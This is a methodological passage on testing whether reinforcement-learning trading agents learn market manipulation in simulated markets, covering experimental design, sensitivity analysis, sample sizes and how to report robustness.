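The experimenter should test a specific claim, such as that an agent rewarded only for profit learns to place orders that earn it at least 8 dollars a session because other traders can see them. "The agent learns to manipulate" is too vague to test. The 8 dollars is the smallest gain she considers worth reporting, perhaps because fees would cancel out anything less. She should write the claim down before she sees any results, because trying five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

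Next the experimenter lists the settings that might matter, which should include price response, trader mix, elasticity and the sequence of fundamental values. *Work Smarter, Not Harder* (Sanchez, Sanchez and Wan, 2020), a tutorial on simulation experiments, calls each setting a factor, its possible values levels, and one combination of levels a design point, which here is one version of the market. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that its estimates of an agent's gains changed with both the assumed price response and the price path. The experimenter can use the calibrated range for settings that calibration has narrowed down, but she needs a wide range for the others.

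Some settings only make sense together. Sanchez and colleagues suggest replacing two linked inputs with one input and a ratio, so an experimenter might vary the number of momentum traders per value trader. She also has to decide what to hold constant. If she fixes the total number of traders, each momentum trader she adds replaces a trader of another type, and the results can't separate the effect of adding one from the effect of removing the other.

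Other settings exist only in some markets. For example, only markets with momentum traders have a look-back period, the number of past prices those traders look at. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) points out that most standard sensitivity analysis methods assume independent inputs that can be combined freely, which isn't true of optional inputs. A simple solution is to run separate experiments for markets with and without momentum traders, and to vary the look-back period only in the markets that have them.

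*Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) describes three processes for the fundamental value that a robustness test could use. The first is the step-by-step mean-reverting sequence used in many of these simulators. The second is its continuous-time counterpart, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The third adds "megashocks", large and infrequent jumps that represent important news. Switching between the first two hardly tests robustness, because they behave almost identically when their settings match. Adding jumps or changing the reversion rate is much more informative, since either can change what traders infer from a sudden price rise.

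### Paired runs and the arm without manipulation

A paired run removes the luck that both simulations share. If profit has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each and the two profits have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the results of two paired runs each have a standard deviation of 100 dollars and their correlation is 0.92, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 40 dollars. Without pairing, it would be 141 dollars, and the experimenter would need 12.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

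The correlation tends to fall as the simulation continues. Once the agent's first order changes a background trader's holdings, that trader's later orders change too, and the two markets diverge. A small pilot experiment can measure the correlation. The experimenter should also run two identical simulations and check that the profit difference is exactly zero. If it isn't, something in the program is drawing random numbers that the two runs don't share.

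An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process can easily disrupt the pairing between two runs, because it lets a simulator save time by calculating the fundamental value only when a trader looks at it. If the manipulator looks at the value at extra times, every other trader then sees a different sequence of values, unless the simulator generated the sequence in advance. Language-model traders are harder to pair, because a hosted model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The experimenter can save each reply and reuse it while the prompts in both runs are identical, but once the prompts differ, the runs are only partly paired.

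The comparison run for a scripted spoofer can leave out the spoof orders. Byrd tested his hand-written spoofer for 20 simulated days in each of 48 configurations and ran its honest mode for 200 days. The longer comparison makes sense because all 48 configurations share it. A common rule of thumb is to make a shared comparison group larger than each test group by a factor of the square root of the number of test groups, which is about seven here.

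Because a learned strategy has no honest version to compare it with, the experimenter can instead block the way it might mislead other traders. To test for spoofing, she can hide the agent's waiting orders from the background traders while still letting those orders trade. The drop in the agent's profit measures how much it gained from others seeing its orders. To test for a pump-and-dump that relies on followers, she can show the momentum traders the price history from a run without the agent, so that they can't follow its purchases. A third run, without the agent, shows how much the other traders gain or lose from its presence.

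### Choosing which markets to simulate

Suppose an agent's gain from manipulation depends on two factors in this way:

| | Thick market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Traders ignore the book | 0 | 0 |
| Traders read the book | 0 | 8 |

The simplest method, changing one factor at a time, can miss an effect that depends on two factors together. Suppose an experimenter starts with a thick market whose traders ignore the book and finds that manipulation gains 0. She finds 0 again when she lets the traders read the book, and again when she returns to the starting point and makes the market thin. She concludes that neither factor matters, but she has never simulated a thin market whose traders read the book, the only one in which manipulation works. Sanchez and colleagues give the same warning with a game of capture the flag, in which a team wins only if it is both fast and stealthy.

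Changing one factor at a time works better from a market where manipulation is already profitable. Starting from the bottom-right cell, either change removes the whole gain of 8, which shows that both conditions are necessary. Zhou and colleagues had this advantage when they tested a trained agent with individual rules switched off. The method is also good for finding thresholds. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes varying one factor across its full range and plotting the result, which might show, for example, that the gain disappears once the book holds more than 400 shares.

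A factorial experiment simulates every combination of factor levels. Here the four cells show that letting traders read the book raises the average gain from 0 to 4, and so does making the market thin. The two factors also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of combinations. A fractional factorial experiment simulates only a subset, chosen so that it can still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair, as long as interactions among three or more factors are small.

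The Morris method repeats the one-at-a-time procedure from many random starting points. Each change of a factor produces an elementary effect, which is the change in the result divided by the size of the step. In the example, the elementary effect of reading the book is 0 in a thick market and 8 in a thin one, so its mean and standard deviation are both 4. A large standard deviation means that a factor either has a non-linear effect or interacts with another factor (*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, 2014), but the method can't distinguish between the two.

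*A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), which applies the Morris method to a model of blood-cell production, also reports the mean of the absolute effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. This could happen in a manipulation test when a market maker is added. The market maker might lower the gain from manipulation by 8 in some markets, because it refills the book, and raise it by 8 in others, because its quotes follow the price. The ordinary mean may then be 0, while the absolute mean is 8.

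With two levels per factor, one Morris sequence visits three of the four cells in the example, so it has a 1/4 chance of missing the profitable one. The chance that five sequences all miss it is about one in a thousand. The method is less reliable when manipulation requires many conditions at once. If it requires five, ten sequences will all miss the profitable combination about one time in eight.

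Sobol indices divide the variance of the results among the factors. The main index of factor $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the gain and $\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]$ is its average when $X_i$ has a given value. If all four cells are equally likely, the average gain is 2 and its variance is $(3 \times 2^2 + 6^2)/4 = 12$. The average is 0 when traders ignore the book and 4 when they read it, and those two averages have a variance of 4. Reading the book therefore explains one third of the variance on its own. A thin market explains another third, and the interaction explains the rest. Each factor also has a total index, which adds its interactions to its main index and is 2/3 here.

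These shares depend on how likely the experimenter considers each market. If she thinks that half of the plausible markets have traders who read the book but only 10% are thin, reading the book explains just 5% of the variance on its own, even though manipulation is impossible without it. The total index for reading the book is 53%, which does reflect its importance, so a low main index is no reason to drop a factor.

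Sobol indices have two further weaknesses in manipulation tests. First, they can give a few extreme markets most of the weight. If the gain is 5 dollars in 99 markets and 500 dollars in one where supply hardly responds to price, that one market accounts for 99% of the variance. Second, randomness within the simulation can look like interaction between factors. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that one variance-based method wrongly counted such randomness in the total indices. In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 6 would raise the variance from 12 to 48. Each factor alone would then explain 8% of the variance, and an experimenter who attributed the rest to interaction would estimate its share at 83% instead of 33%. Averaging 100 runs per market would lower that estimate to about 35%.

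The table compares how many different markets each method needs, assuming ten Morris sequences and a basic sample of 1,000 for the Sobol indices.

| Method | 6 factors | 12 factors | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 13 | Nothing, from the top-left cell |
| Full factorial | 64 | 4,096 | Both effects and their interaction |
| Fractional factorial | 32 | 256 | The same, if higher interactions are small |
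| Morris | 70 | 130 | Both factors matter and may interact |
| Sobol | 8,000 | 14,000 | One third each, one third interaction |

The last figure matches *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), in which a variance-based analysis with twelve inputs takes 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a basic Morris analysis. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to fit a statistical model to a few hundred simulated markets and calculate the indices from that model. But a smooth model may average away a small range of market settings where manipulation is profitable, which is often what the experimenter is looking for.

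*'One size does not fit all'* (2020) argues that no single method suits every agent-based model and that the choice should depend on the model's purpose. With up to about eight factors, the best way to find out where manipulation stops working is probably to run a factorial experiment, then start from a market where manipulation is profitable and plot the effect of changing one factor at a time. With more factors, a Morris analysis can first shorten the list. Sobol indices are mainly useful for dividing uncertainty about the size of the gain among the factors, if the experimenter can defend the probabilities she assigns to the markets.

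### Frozen and retrained agents

A frozen-policy test reuses the trained agent, so it takes little compute. It shows whether that agent's strategy still works in a new market. A retraining test shows whether an agent can learn to manipulate that market, perhaps with a different strategy. The experimenter needs both, because the result of either test alone can be misleading.

| Frozen agent | Retrained agents | Likely explanation |
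|---|---|---|
| Still gains | Gain | The change doesn't matter much |
| Stops gaining | Gain | The old strategy was tuned to the old market |
| Stops gaining | Don't gain | The opportunity disappeared or became too hard to learn |
| Still gains | Don't gain | The opportunity exists, but training missed it |

If neither agent gains, a scripted manipulator or a direct search for profitable trades can help show whether any opportunity is left. A frozen agent can also fail simply because its inputs are unlike any it received in training. If it trained with about 12 orders on each side of the book and there are now 100, its neural network's output may be close to arbitrary. Expressing inputs relative to the market's usual level, such as orders as a multiple of average depth, reduces this problem.

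Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did much of this in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. They created nine markets by combining three levels of the gap between a market maker's best buy and sell prices with three levels of the distance between its successive orders. They averaged their results over 40,000 simulations. One spoofer always offered its share for sale one price unit above its estimate of the final value. For another, they tried prices up to 200 units above that estimate and picked the best one for each market. A third learned its price by reinforcement learning over 2,500 simulations.

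Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was still much less profitable in liquid markets when they tuned the spoofer to each market. This makes liquidity a more convincing explanation than if they had tested only the fixed spoofer, whose price might not have suited those markets. Acting often was critical for the spoofer in highly liquid markets but mattered less in illiquid ones, so an experiment in only one kind of market would have given the wrong impression of how much speed matters. But all nine markets had twelve zero-intelligence traders and twelve belief learners, so the design can't show whether the effect of liquidity depends on the trader mix.

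### How many runs are enough

With $n$ paired runs whose differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the smallest effect that an experiment will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$d = \frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With the 40 dollars from the earlier example, detecting a gain of 8 dollars takes 196 pairs. The smallest detectable effect falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain of 80 cents takes 19,600 pairs, a hundred times as many. If an experimenter has only 20 pairs, the smallest gain she can detect is 25 dollars, and she can conclude almost nothing about a gain of 8 dollars from a result that isn't significant.

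This calculation treats the agent as fixed, but training also involves chance. Reinforcement learning agents start from random settings and explore at random, so two agents trained in the same way can end up with different strategies. A claim about what agents learn therefore needs several training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

Testing one agent more often can't replace restarts. Suppose the true gains of separately trained agents have a standard deviation of 6 dollars. With ten restarts and 200 test pairs for each, the standard error of the average gain is

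$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2 + 40^2/200}{10}} \approx 2.1.$$

Using four times as many restarts would halve the standard error, while using ten times as many test pairs would lower it only to 1.9. An experimenter who treated the 2,000 pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.9, which is far too small.

Restarts matter even more when no agent manipulates. If agents learn to manipulate in one training run out of five, there is still an 11% chance that none will in ten restarts. Seeing no manipulation in ten restarts is compatible with agents learning it in up to about 26% of runs, using a one-sided 95% limit.

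The experimenter also needs held-out sequences of fundamental values and other random draws that were not used in training. She should use one set to choose between agents and a separate set for the final result. Suppose ten agents all have a true gain of zero, and each measured average has a standard error of 2 dollars. The best of the ten will appear to gain about 3 dollars on average, because she picked the luckiest. Testing it again on new sequences removes this bias. With recorded data, she should hold out whole days, preferably later ones, because neighbouring minutes of the same day are affected by the same news.

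Large experiments also produce false alarms. If an experimenter tests 32 markets at the 5% level and none offers an opportunity for manipulation, she should still expect one or two significant results by chance. She can require stronger evidence for each market, or rerun the markets with significant results using new random draws.

### Traders who adapt and a second simulator

If, for example, the agent gains 8 dollars a session and the belief learners lose 30, the experimenter should ask whether the learners would keep trading the same way. At a minimum, she can repeat the equilibrium search with the manipulator present, as Wang and colleagues did, and offer the background traders at least one defence, such as ignoring large orders that have just appeared.

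A more demanding test is to train the two sides in turn. The background traders learn against the manipulator for a while, then the manipulator learns against the retrained traders, and so on. The manipulator's gain may shrink to nothing, settle at a lower level, or keep rising and falling. In the last case, the experimenter should report the range rather than the value when training stopped.

Traders who learn against only one manipulator may memorise its habits. For example, if they learn to ignore orders for exactly 200 shares, a manipulator will still fool them with an order for 190. The experimenter can check by testing the traders against manipulators from other training restarts. If they resist only the one they trained against, they haven't learned a general defence, and a low gain for the manipulator in the final round is weak evidence that adaptation stops manipulation.

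Repeating the experiment in a second simulator tests whether the finding depends on design choices the experimenter may not have noticed making, such as the order in which the exchange handles simultaneous messages. The second simulator should have different code and preferably different background traders. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments in PyMarketSim, with the same types of background trader as earlier spoofing studies by members of the same research group. The agreement between those studies is useful, but it doesn't show that the results would hold with other types of trader.

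Before comparing gains, the experimenter should match the two simulators on basic properties, such as how far a purchase of 100 shares moves the price and how long the effect lasts. Otherwise she may be comparing a liquid market with an illiquid one. The frozen agent often can't run in the new simulator because the inputs have a different format. She can instead test a script that imitates the agent's main sequence of orders, then train new agents. If the results agree across both simulators, the finding probably doesn't come from a programming detail of either one, though both could still share a mistaken assumption about real traders.

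### A sample test plan

The plan below tests the claim that an agent gains at least 8 dollars a session because others can see its orders. It compares visible with hidden orders in each pair and assumes the standard deviations used above. The levels are illustrative, and a real plan would take them from calibration where possible.

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Price response: shares offered within 5 cents | 1,000 | 100 |
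| Share of traders who read the book | 0% | 50% |
| Momentum traders per value trader | 0 | 1 |
| Elasticity: standard deviation of private values | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reversion rate of fundamental value | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Jumps in fundamental value per day | 0 | 2 on average |

| Stage | Markets | Training runs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test in the original market | 1 | 10 | 2,000 |
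| Frozen agents, fractional factorial | 32 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Frozen agents, nine levels of the two strongest factors | 18 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Retrained agents, four combinations of those factors | 4 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Five rounds of adaptation in a profitable market | 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Retrained agents in a second simulator | 4 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Total | | 140 | 30,000 |

The 140 training runs in the adaptation stage cover only the manipulator, and training the background traders would require more. The 30,000 pairs of tests take 60,000 simulated sessions. If each training run took 2,500 sessions, as for the learning spoofer of Gu and colleagues, the 140 runs would take 350,000, almost six times as many as the tests. The plan therefore uses frozen agents to decide which markets justify retraining.

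However, the plan may never train an agent in a market where the original strategy fails but another kind of manipulation would work. It would be sensible to also retrain agents in two or three markets where the frozen agents gained nothing.

In the factorial stage, every market contributes to the estimate for every factor, so 200 pairs per market are enough to detect a factor that changes the average gain by about 2.80 dollars. In the earlier example, each factor changed the average by 4 dollars. If a gain of 8 dollars appeared only when three conditions held at once, each of those factors would change the average by only 2 dollars, and the plan would detect such a factor only about half the time. The experimenter should therefore look at the 32 individual results as well as the averages.

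Testing a factor at only two levels can also miss effects between them. Goldstein's trading algorithms colluded at low and high noise but not at intermediate noise, so testing only the extremes would have made collusion look robust to noise. The nine-level stage guards against this, but only for the two factors it covers.

### Four possible results

Suppose the two strongest factors are whether traders read the order book and how many shares are on offer. The table shows invented average gains in markets where traders read the book, with 95% confidence intervals across training restarts.

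| Result | Thick book | Thin book | Thin book, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 9 ± 5 | 11 ± 5 | 9 ± 5 |
| Conditional on one mechanism | 0 ± 5 | 8 ± 5 | 9 ± 5 |
| Confined to one simulator | 9 ± 5 | 11 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| Undetectable | 3 ± 15 | 6 ± 15 | −2 ± 15 |

If the finding holds across the tested ranges, after retraining and adaptation, and in both simulators, the experimenter can say that agents learn this kind of manipulation in a broad class of simulated markets. The intervals include true gains from about 4 to 16 dollars, so she should claim that there is a gain but be more cautious about its size. She should also list the ranges she tested, since her results don't cover a market with ten times as many shares on offer as her thickest one.

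When the gain appears only with a thin book, the claim should include that condition. For example, "Agents gained about 8 dollars with 100 shares within 5 cents, and we found no gain with 1,000" is accurate, while "agents manipulate illiquid markets" covers many markets that nobody simulated. This may well be the most useful of the four results, because it shows which feature of a real market someone would have to measure next. The nine-level plot can narrow down where between 100 and 1,000 shares the gain disappears.

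A gain that appears in only one simulator may be due to a programming error, a free profit built into the price rule, or a real difference between the simulators' traders. The experimenter can look for the cause by making the simulators more alike one feature at a time, for instance by giving both the same rule for cancelling old orders. If the gain disappears when she changes how the exchange handles simultaneous orders, she has probably found a flaw in the simulator. If it disappears when she replaces one plausible type of trader with another, the finding is conditional on the type of trader. Until she knows the cause, she should name the simulator whenever she reports the gain.

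The last row can easily be mistaken for evidence that there was no manipulation. An interval of 0 ± 5 rules out the 8 dollars that the experimenter set out to detect, but 3 ± 15 is compatible with no gain, a gain of 8 and a gain of 18. Narrowing the interval to ± 5 would take about nine times as many restarts if most of the variation comes from training. Testing a scripted manipulator in paired runs first may take less computing. If the script clearly gains, manipulation can be profitable in this market, but the agents didn't reliably learn to do it. If even a good script gains less than 8 dollars, more training runs are probably not worthwhile.

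The report should include every market tested, including those where the gain disappeared, and the number of restarts that failed. In the two-by-two example, a report of only the profitable cell would show a gain of 8, but readers would need the other three cells to see that the gain occurs only in a thin market with traders who read the order book.
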